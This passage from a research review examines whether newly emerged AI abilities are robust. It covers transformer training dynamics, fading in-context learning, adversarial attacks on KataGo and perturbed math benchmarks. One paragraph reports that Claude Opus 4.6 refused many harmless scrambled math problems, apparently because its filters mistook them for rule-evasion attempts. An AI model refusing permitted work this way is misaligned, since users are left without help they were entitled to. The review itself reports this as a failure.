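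*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) found a similar gap in small transformers trained on eight tasks such as sorting and multiplication. The log-probability of the correct answer passed its halfway mark 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy reached 50%. When the log-probability passed that mark, accuracy was usually between 0 and 15%. A smooth measure can therefore show progress long before the model is useful.

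### Success and failure at the same size

Scaling studies usually train one model of each size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many of each size, changing only the random seed. In one experiment, they trained 200 transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the scores fell into two clusters, one high and one low, with few runs in between.

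As the networks grew, the most common score jumped at a particular size, but the average score and the share of runs scoring above 20% mostly rose more gradually. Someone who trained only one network of each size could see either a sudden jump or a steady climb, depending on the random starts.

The scoring method does not explain the clusters. Zhao and colleagues also measured each network's loss on the worst token of each answer, which changes smoothly as the network improves, and still found two groups. Some size thresholds were also real. On a counting task, no one-layer network of any width could handle sequences longer than those in training. But some runs succeeded at sizes well below the size at which most did.

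The counting task also shows how an average can mislead. As the networks became wider, average accuracy first fell and then rose, but accuracy among the runs that scored above 50% rose throughout. The average fell at first because a smaller share of runs succeeded.

Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so the researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an already trained model with half a billion parameters, and reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values. They then trained 80 copies on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, some copies scored near zero and the rest scored 25% or more. Guessing scores 25%, so the split was mainly between copies that had relearned to answer with a valid letter and copies that had not. This split is therefore weak evidence about sudden gains in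 knowledge or reasoning.

Their grammar experiment is more informative. It used the same kind of question as the earlier unicorn example, where a network can learn either the correct structural rule or a word-order heuristic. With training data that mostly favoured the structural rule, three-layer networks tended to score about 70% on the test questions, so they followed neither rule consistently. Six-layer networks were more consistent. Most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently followed the wrong rule.

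### Learning where to look

Zhao and colleagues compared networks at the end of training, while *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* examined when abilities appear during training, using ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. One task gave the model a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number. The researchers counted a run as having the ability if the model's top choice for the next token was correct at the end of training. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes passed, but some smaller models did not. The training step at which the ability appeared varied between runs of the same size, and larger models acquired it earlier on average.

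*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), the companion article, describes a 410-million-parameter run in which the probability of the correct number stayed near zero for most of training and then rose quickly to about 0.6. Probability is a smooth measure, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause this jump. However, the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the rise may have been gradual between them.

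To find out what had changed, the researchers compared the first checkpoint that solved the prompt with the one before it. They computed each attention head's pattern (how much attention it pays to each earlier position in the text) in the later model and imposed it on the same head in the earlier model, changing nothing else. They tested the heads one at a time, then imposed the patterns of the 16 most helpful heads together, which reproduced most of the gain.

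Some of these patterns were easy to interpret. In the copying task, one head had begun to attend to the previous token and another to the number that the model needed to copy. In the name-tracking task, a head had moved most of its attention from "John" to "Mary". The earlier model could evidently use the right information once it attended to the right tokens. However, the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt used to measure the gain, so the restored share may be somewhat too high. Dahiya and Blondin's transplant was also more demanding, because they moved a head's parameters and the head still had to find the repeated name.

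Experiments on artificial tasks help explain why these patterns take so long to learn. In one, each output bit depended on whether an odd number of three particular bits in a 16-bit input were ones. A one-layer transformer learned the output bits one at a time, with a sudden drop in loss for each, in an order that depended on the random start. When the researchers pushed its attention towards the relevant bits, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. With 32 input bits and no such help, networks almost always failed to learn within 10,000 steps unless the pattern was very simple. Adding attention heads helped, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. That could be why larger models acquire these abilities sooner.

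*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) studied the period before the jump. Small transformers read a list of numbers and had to output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair, with sums wrapping round as on a clock. The networks soon got the first output right, since it only required copying, but for the rest they tended to repeat one token. Meanwhile, their attention gradually shifted towards the correct positions. This resembles the hidden progress before grokking, except that every training example was new, so the networks had nothing to memorize.

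Gopalani and Hu then gave new networks some of the parts of a finished one. The plateau disappeared when the new networks received the finished attention patterns, but remained when they received the finished neuron layers or embeddings (the network's internal codes for tokens). Before the jump, the networks had a solution to the easiest part of the task, which is different from a fragile version of the final method.

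### Is a sudden ability robust from the start?

The tests behind these results were not designed to answer this question. A direct test would take the first checkpoint with the ability and try it repeatedly on the same questions, on slightly altered ones and on unfamiliar ones. The three studies with the most relevant evidence used much narrower tests:

| Study | What counted as success | Test inputs | When tested |
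|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, addition | More than 20% of sums exactly right | Longer sums than any in training | End of training |
| *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* | Correct token ranked first | One prompt per task, plus a check on further copying prompts | During training |
| Billa | At least 50% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 1,000 examples per task and difficulty level, of the kind used in training | During training |

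The limited evidence suggests that these abilities are not fully robust when they first appear. If a model gives the correct number a probability of 0.6 and samples its answers from its probabilities, it will be wrong 40% of the time and will get four tries in a row right only about 13% of the time. Scoring only the model's top choice hides this inconsistency.

The further copying prompts also suggest that the ability starts out narrow. Within a single run, the model learned to complete different strings at different steps. On average, the 16 most helpful heads for one string and the 16 for another had about six in common, compared with about 1.5 expected by chance. The researchers suggest that the model may learn how to copy at one time and when to apply that skill at another. They limited this comparison to runs that could copy every string they tried. Only seven of the ten 410-million-parameter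 runs were included, so the other three, which had passed on the original string, apparently failed on another.

A model can improve suddenly on one prompt while improving slowly on the task as a whole. If it goes from failure to success on different prompts at different points in training, its accuracy over many prompts rises gradually.

Billa found a larger delay between easy and hard versions of a task. At step 4,700, a network with 7.4 million parameters reached 50% accuracy at multiplying a one-digit number by a two-digit number. It did not reach 50% on pairs of two-digit numbers until step 56,000, even though its training data included both kinds of problem from the beginning.

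Among the networks that Zhao and colleagues counted as successful, larger ones were still more accurate on long sums. These networks had learned something that worked on sums longer than those in their training data, but many still made mistakes on such sums. The researchers tested the networks only at the end of training, so the results cannot show whether the ability was weaker when it first appeared.

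### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

A language model's loss is an average over a great many predictions. If the model learns many small skills suddenly but at different times, the jumps blend into a smooth curve. That curve can be easy to extend to a longer run or a larger model even if it doesn't show when the model will learn any one skill.

Runs with different random starts show the same contrast. When Zhao and colleagues retrained their 80 copies of Qwen, losses on ordinary text formed one smooth cluster, while those on MMLU split into groups. *PolyPythias* found that average benchmark accuracy was similar across most runs of the same size, but that the runs agreed only moderately on individual answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

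Even average scores on a benchmark can be hard to predict from loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on the set-up. On one test of commonsense questions, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another that used a different number of answer options.

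This limits what evaluators can learn by testing a model partway through training. Barez and colleagues warn that such tests offer limited assurance about the finished model if a little more training can add an ability, including a dangerous one.

Some abilities appear at predictable times. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that the timing of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, could be predicted from the amount of text in each training step. The timing varied little across three random starts.

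Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, went further and predicted when an ability would appear in individual runs. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with identical settings and different random starts. Between steps 5,650 and 7,400, the models learned to continue repeated sequences. Earlier in each run, an attention head began attending to the previous token, which is one part of the method the models later used to continue the sequences. This gave a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training run. The best warning based on training loss came 50 steps ahead.

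Howe then tested the forecasting rule on new runs without changing it. With a wider network, the ability arrived within the predicted 300-step window in all ten runs, and with a different artificial language it did so in nine out of ten. Changing the learning rate or batch size altered the number of steps between the warning sign and the ability, but the ratio of the steps at which they appeared was more stable. The ability typically arrived at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning sign appeared.

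The method depends on knowing which component to watch, and for most abilities nobody does. The component can also form for reasons unrelated to the ability. Howe set up ten runs in which the ability could not develop, using a language where attending to the previous token was useful in itself, and the warning sign appeared in all ten. These false alarms disappeared when early signs of copying in the model's output were also required. Even when the method correctly forecasts an ability's arrival, the ability may not last. In Pythia's 70-million-parameter model, the strongest copying head's score on Howe's measure reached 0.93 and later fell to 0.36.

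## Two exceptions: in-context learning that fades and Go programs that stay beatable

The copying head that weakened in Pythia's 70-million-parameter model contributes to a broader ability called in-context learning. A model with this ability can use information in the prompt, such as a few worked examples, to do a task it did not train on. A model can instead rely on knowledge stored in its weights, but that covers only what was in the training data. In some small networks, in-context learning arrives early and then fades, whereas it should arrive late and stay if training always made abilities more general.

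### In-context learning that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers to label handwritten characters. Each training example showed eight labeled images, then a ninth for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. But each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorize the labels of all 1,600 characters. Either method could solve every training example.

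Two tests distinguished the methods. In one, the researchers replaced the labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random for each prompt, so memorized labels were useless and guessing scored 50%. In the other, none of the eight images matched the ninth, so the network needed a memorized label.

Accuracy on the first test rose and later fell, while accuracy on the second slowly increased. The training loss kept falling throughout, so it did not show that in-context learning was fading. Some of the same researchers had used this set-up in 2022 but stopped training after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked. Many of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

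The fading occurred at every network depth tested, and also when token representations from Llama language models replaced the images. It was slower in wider networks and with more characters to learn. Making some characters moderately more common than others delayed the fading, but when the distribution was very uneven, in-context learning never appeared.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, stopped the decline, at least for the length of these runs, although too strong a penalty brought the decline back. This suggests that the in-context method needs smaller weights than memorization does. Singh and colleagues describe the fading as, in a sense, the opposite of grokking, but the penalty's effect fits Varma and colleagues' theory that weight decay favours whichever method needs smaller weights. Unlike ungrokking, the fading happened without any change to the training data.

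### Two methods that share parts

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) returned to the problem with a simpler network, which had two layers and no neuron blocks. They gave it two labelled images of characters and a third to label. In-context learning gave way to a hybrid method rather than pure memory. The network remembered which label belonged to a character, but could produce that label only if it appeared somewhere in the prompt.

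To see which method the network mainly used, the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt. A network that matches images gives the swapped label, while one that uses the hybrid method gives the original label from training. The network mostly gave the swapped label early in training and the original label by the end.

Both methods used heads in the second layer that found a label in the prompt and copied it to the output. During this change, the first-layer heads went from linking each label to the image before it to attending mainly to their own position. When the researchers put the finished second layer into earlier checkpoints, those checkpoints behaved almost as before, except at the very start of training. When they froze the first layer at a given checkpoint, the network's behaviour stopped changing.

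The shared parts also help explain why in-context learning appears at all, because the hybrid method that eventually replaces it first helps it form. When the researchers randomized the labels in every prompt, so that only in-context learning could work, the network struggled to learn. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a network that had already switched to the hybrid method.

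Singh and colleagues captured this mixture of competition and cooperation in a small mathematical model. In simplified form,

loss = (in-context error + μ) × hybrid error + α × conflict

The conflict term is large when the parts specific to each method are both active, and α sets its strength. Eliminating either error would bring the product to zero if μ were zero, but when μ is above zero, only the hybrid method can do so. The two errors depend on some of the same parameters, so reducing one helps reduce the other. The hybrid method is slower to learn because its own part has 160 values, compared with 20 for the in-context method. In simulations, the in-context error fell quickly, then rose again as the hybrid method caught up.

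The model predicts that in-context learning will last if it is both faster to learn and just as accurate in the end. To test this, the researchers put an exact copy of the image to be labelled in the prompt, instead of a different drawing of the same character. This made matching easier, and in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers another explanation, which applies to models trained on a limited set of tasks. Under this explanation, training always pushes the model towards memorizing those tasks, but a rough approximation of the memorized solution is close to the general solution. The model therefore generalizes while its fit is rough and loses that ability as the fit becomes more exact. If so, early generality can be a by-product of incomplete training. Both explanations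 may be right, for different kinds of task.

### Whether large language models are at risk

In 2023, Singh and colleagues wrote that nobody had documented this fading in large language models. They suggested that natural text may delay it, because text contains many different words with very unequal frequencies. Weight decay, which developers commonly use, may also protect against it. The 2025 result suggests that text may offer another protection because its words often recur exactly.

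The 2025 experiments again used small networks and artificial tasks, and the fading was much slower in the larger of the two networks. Large language models do learn from their prompts. The evidence therefore gives little reason to expect a large model to lose this ability, but it does show that a general method can disappear even while the loss is falling. Developers who train small models for an unusually long time could check for this by testing in-context learning separately during training.

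### Beating a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. It combines a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits per move, and with 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

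Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat the Go program KataGo. These adversaries played repeatedly against fixed copies of KataGo and could query its network to predict its replies. The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

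They repeated the training against the patched program and got an adversary with a different trick. The adversary builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of stones, and the adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring at many points, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. Often the estimate collapses only one move before KataGo loses the ring.

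This "cyclic" adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, where KataGo can take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, so it wins by exploiting a specific weakness and not by playing well.

People can exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By contrast, when the world's strongest player, Shin Jinseo, played KataGo in July 2026, Shin received a two-stone head start and a time advantage because humans can no longer compete with top programs on even terms, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). Shin won the match 2–1 (Now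 Finance, 2026). Shin won the second game by conventional means, protecting the initial lead with careful play, according to *Yangcheng Evening News* (2026).

KataGo's training seems to have removed some weaknesses while creating or exposing others. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on the finished network also worked well on a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on an earlier one. An attack developed against that earlier checkpoint did not work well on the later networks.

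### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was already part of KataGo's official training, where a small share of practice games had begun from positions featuring the cyclic attack since December 2022. For the second, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. For the third, they trained a new Go program that used a transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods.

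They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. These are their results, with one further figure from *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary:

| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
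| Nine rounds of training, final adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

With the defences, KataGo learned to beat almost any fixed attack, and some new attacks stopped working when it searched more. But new attacks still took relatively little computing power to train. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits, already a superhuman setting, took less than 5% of the amount used to train its opponent.

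All the adversaries in the table used versions of the cyclic attack. The versions differed in details, such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it, that make the defence little harder or easier for a human. Learning to handle one version did not reliably help KataGo with the next, which suggests it had learned to recognize particular patterns without learning a general rule about rings. Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

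KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks judge whether stones are safe by a local rule that fails on large groups. The transformer's losses show that convolution is not the only cause, although a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause. A program that practises against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so it may never encounter the positions that would expose them.

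Training against a varied population of opponents might help. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such methods made programs harder to exploit in a different two-player game. Even so, a newly trained adversary eventually beat every program more than half the time.

KataGo's training site announced stronger networks in March and April 2026, and the Go analysis service AI Sensei says in *Transformers are here* that a newer transformer version of KataGo misreads complicated fights less often. Neither source reports a test against newly trained adversaries. The direct evidence still comes mainly from Tseng and colleagues, whose transformer result is a reason not to assume that the new design has fixed the problem.

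### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Average-case performance is how well a system does on the inputs it usually receives, while worst-case performance is how well it does on the most damaging input an opponent can find. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a program plays incorrectly from only one in a million positions. Ordinary games would rarely reveal the flaw, but an opponent who could steer the game to one of those positions could win every time.

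One reply to the Go results is that they set too strict a standard. The claim that abilities become robust is about repeated tries, small changes and unfamiliar inputs, not success against an opponent that has trained for months to find a flaw. No practical program plays Go perfectly. KataGo had been widely used since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. It was already very dependable for analysing normal games.

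That reply is right about perfect play, but Tseng and colleagues also used a more modest standard, under which a program only has to avoid game-losing blunders that a human would not make. KataGo did not meet that standard. The ring is an unfamiliar position that amateurs can learn to handle, so KataGo was also brittle in the narrow-mechanism sense. Finding the flaw took a determined search, but people who knew about it could reproduce it without searching.

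## Mathematics problems across model generations

Researchers have tested language models on similar mathematics problems for years, so the results show how one ability has changed across generations. A common starting point is GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da et al., 2024) reports that in June 2024 the best models answered more than 95% of the test questions correctly.

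These tests record only answers, not how the model reached them, so they don't show why an answer is wrong. The model may have relied on having seen the published questions in training, it may use a rule that only works for familiar wording, or it may just not be very good at mathematics yet.

### New questions of the same difficulty

Contamination occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. To measure its effect, Zhang and colleagues had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems, without help from AI. The researchers asked for problems with a given number of steps and showed the writers three GSM8K problems of about that length. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended solution, and the researchers discarded any problem whose answers differed. They also removed some problems so that the remaining answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

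The two sets seem well matched. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones.

The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. The gap appeared in almost every version of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models. It tended to be larger in models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K test questions, which suggests that these models had partly memorized the questions. The strongest models of the time showed little or no gap.

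Leaked questions had inflated the weaker models' scores but accounted for only part of their ability. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems and still solved more than half of them.

### New names and numbers

GSM1k tested whether models could solve new problems, but not whether they could solve the same problem with different details. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, such as a discount on phone bills above $10, and versions with an irrelevant statement. Four of the models scored as follows:

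| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took the drops as a sign that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The paper became widely known, but the second column of scores is weaker evidence than it looks.

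Part of the problem is chance. If a model has a probability p of getting each question right, its score on N questions has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/N)

With p = 0.87 and 100 questions, the standard deviation is 3.4 percentage points. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made this argument in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that 21 of the 25 models showed no significant difference between the original and altered questions, while three did significantly worse on the altered questions and one did significantly better. When they compared seven models from different families as a group, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

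Two of the four significant differences, those for Gemma 7B and Llama3-8B, may be mistakes in the published table. For each model, the versions with and without instruction tuning have identical scores on the altered questions, although their scores on the originals differ by 17 points for Gemma 7B and 13 points for Llama3-8B. One version's scores could have been copied into the other's row.

Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that treated the score on the 100 original questions as exact. In a later version of the paper, they accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

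The altered questions also contained larger numbers. In one template, the original question had 62 toys, but the altered versions had between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, would do all three calculations correctly 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost overall, though the estimate covers only this template.

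Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the numbers were larger across the whole set. They retested 20 open models with a method that accounted for which original question each altered one came from. Eight models showed a significant change, and the size of the numbers explained half of those cases. For five of the eight, the change was not significant under any of four other prompt formats. With only 100 original questions, though, such a test could easily miss a real drop of a few points.

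Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer model, lost little accuracy when questions were altered. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both*, gave it 1,000 pairs of original and altered questions, and its accuracy fell from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the altered versions. In 18 pairs it answered only the original correctly, and in five it answered only the altered version correctly. The drop was no smaller when the model wrote Python code to do the calculations, so arithmetic slips probably don't explain it. On one question, the model gave about the same wrong answer every time, with or without code, which suggests that it consistently misread the question.

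But Haiku 4.5 may have been trained on the altered questions, which weakens the comparison with 2024. Although the questions were designed to get around contamination, Apple had published them by the time the model came out.

### Statements that should not matter

The larger drops in the last column of the table are much harder to attribute to chance, and Ivanova and colleagues found them significant for every model. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 190, but both Llama3-8B and OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185.

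This looks like a surface heuristic, because the models mistakenly turned a number in the text into an operation. Showing them eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant statement generally didn't fix the mistake.

Alternatively, the models may have assumed the added statement mattered because it was in the question. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant statements, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. Across all 945 usable questions, the drops in accuracy were similar to those in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then picked out the 117 questions whose added statement was clearly irrelevant, and on those the drops were only 0 to 2 points.

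The post presents this as evidence that the 2024 findings no longer apply to the best models. But GPT-4o was in the original study, and its drop also nearly vanished. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the questions than about progress between generations.

The filter may also have been too strict. It removed a statement that an item had been on sale for €12 the month before, which a careful reader would ignore when working out the current price. A language model used to filter out confusing statements may remove the ones that confuse language models. Some of the original errors were also clearly genuine. One question asked how much Liam should pay now and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year. o1-preview answered with last year's prices.

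*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) found a clearer difference between models. Golsefid used the same 100 original questions and added sentences that an AI judge had confirmed were irrelevant. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gave more weight to heavily altered questions, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 0.89 on the original questions to 0.68 with the added sentences. The score of the reasoning model o4-mini fell from 0.98 to 0.97, and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no drop.

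All three models had learned to ignore irrelevant details, but when a question rested on an impossible premise, they pointed this out only 7 to 8% of the time and otherwise tended to calculate an answer. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for a final number. But when a question left out essential information, the models noticed more than 90% of the time with the same prompt.

### Scrambled competition problems

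As grade-school problems became too easy, researchers moved to competitions such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high-school contest. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 contests in 13 ways. For example, they reversed the order of the words, wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid, or alternated its words with those of another problem. Each change was reversible and did not affect the mathematics. Where a change needed decoding, the prompt explained how.

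Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro across the 13 changes. It fell by 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B, two open models that did well on the unaltered problems. All the models handled changes such as inserting "not not" before a word fairly well, but the open models had much more trouble when a change broke words into separate characters.

That pattern suggests many of the failures happened before the model started on the mathematics. Rearranged letters are hard for a model whose tokens often contain several letters. When the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems and Qwen3-30B solved 16%. When the text ran up and down the columns, Gemini solved 65% and Qwen almost none. The researchers also counted an answer as wrong if it reached a limit of 32,000 tokens, and a model that uses many tokens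 on decoding has fewer left for the problem.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, almost as much as the weakest open model, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. A refusal still fails the user, but it is not evidence of weak reasoning. Reporting only accuracy would make Claude and Nemotron look similarly fragile.

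To avoid the decoding problem, the researchers also gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew, apparently because their working on those problems interfered with the last one. The best commercial models lost less accuracy.

### Ordinary rewording

In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) tested models on the kind of rewording a teacher might do. They took 130 high-school competition problems and made four new versions of each, changing the story and the variable names but keeping the numbers and the answer. For example, a problem about dog walkers became one about book collectors.

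Of the 34 models, some small ones lost the most. OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B fell from 75.4% to 63.8%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 9.6 points. GPT-5 fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at about 96%. GPT-5's drop was no larger than the value of one original problem, 0.77 points. Many of the other differences, typically between 2 and 6 points, are also hard to distinguish from chance with so few problems.

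A strong model can still be unreliable on individual problems, which an average can hide. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from olympiad-style problems. GPT-5.2 solved one problem every time in its original form but only 60% of the time after rewording. On another problem, typing errors reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 60% to 30%.

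These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such failures are. The rates are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten tries per version. With so few tries, a fall from six successes to three could easily be luck. Gemini was also inconsistent before anyone added the typing errors. The examples do show that problems near the limit of the best models' ability are the place to look for brittleness, since grade-school questions are now too easy to reveal much.

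### From answers to proofs

All these tests are graded only on the final answer, which a model can sometimes get right by guessing or with a faulty argument. A proof has to justify every step. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave reasoning models the six problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad of March 2025 within hours of their release, so leaked questions could not have helped. Expert graders gave Gemini 2.5 Pro about 25% of the points and every other model less than 5%.

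Similar models were already doing well in competitions that required only answers. One common fault in their proofs was generalizing a pattern from a few small cases without proving that it always held. That heuristic often produces the right number, so it can earn full marks on AIME. Grading the proofs exposed this narrow mechanism, which answer-only scoring had hidden.

Four months later, in July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language and worked within the contestants' time limits. Comparing these results with the March test somewhat exaggerates the speed of progress, because that test used publicly available models, while the companies had not yet released their July systems.

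About a year after that, AI began to solve well-known open problems in large numbers. The LessWrong author djbinder found in "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (December 2026) that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. In November 2026, sixteen months after the gold medals, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

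Leaked answers cannot explain these results, because nobody had the answers. Surface heuristics alone also seem unlikely to produce a correct proof of this kind. But a solved problem shows only that a method worked at least once, and a count of solved problems leaves out the failed attempts. Mathematicians can check a proof, sometimes with software such as Lean that verifies every step, so they can run a model many times and keep a proof that is correct. A count of solved problems is therefore closer to pass@k than to pass^k.

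Proof writing only partly fits the idea that abilities start out brittle, because most models tested in March 2025 could barely write proofs at all. Their ability to find answers was a clearer case of brittleness, since it relied partly on guesses they could not justify.

### Separating the three explanations

Leaked questions, surface heuristics and lack of skill can all produce a drop that shrinks in later models. Suppose a model does each step of a problem correctly with probability q, and an altered version needs five steps instead of three. Its chances of success are then

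q³ on the original  and  q⁵ on the altered version.

With q = 0.90, these are 73% and 59%, a gap of 14 points. With q = 0.99, they are 97% and 95%, a gap of 2 points. The second model looks much more robust, although it uses the same method and just makes fewer mistakes.

This simple account does not fit all of the results from Mirzadeh and colleagues. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 79.1% to 41.8% when a question gained two conditions. If every step were equally hard, the longer questions would need about 3.7 times as many steps as the shorter ones, which seems too many. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives about 2.4 times. The extra conditions may have been harder than the original steps, especially for the weaker model, or a heuristic that worked on short questions may have failed on longer ones, but the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

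To detect the effect of leaked questions, a tester can compare a model's scores on published problems with its scores on new ones of the same difficulty, as GSM1k did. The new problems must be newer than each model's training data. This matters especially when comparing generations, because a problem that was new to the older model may have been public for years by the time the newer one was trained.

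Surface heuristics should cause errors even when both versions of a problem are new, and they should repeatedly produce particular wrong answers, such as 185 kiwis. A newer model that gets more ordinary problems right but keeps making the same mistake on the altered ones has become more skilled without losing the heuristic. Golsefid's results on impossible premises look like this. The stronger o4-mini made fewer mistakes on ordinary questions than GPT-4o-mini but was no better at detecting questions that made no sense.

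A lack of skill should also cause errors on new problems in their ordinary form, and more errors as the number of steps grows. Testers can reduce its influence by comparing an older and a newer model only on problems that both solve consistently in the original form. They need separate attempts for choosing these problems and for measuring the drop in accuracy. Otherwise, some problems will be included because a model solved them by luck, and they will seem to have become harder when it later fails them.

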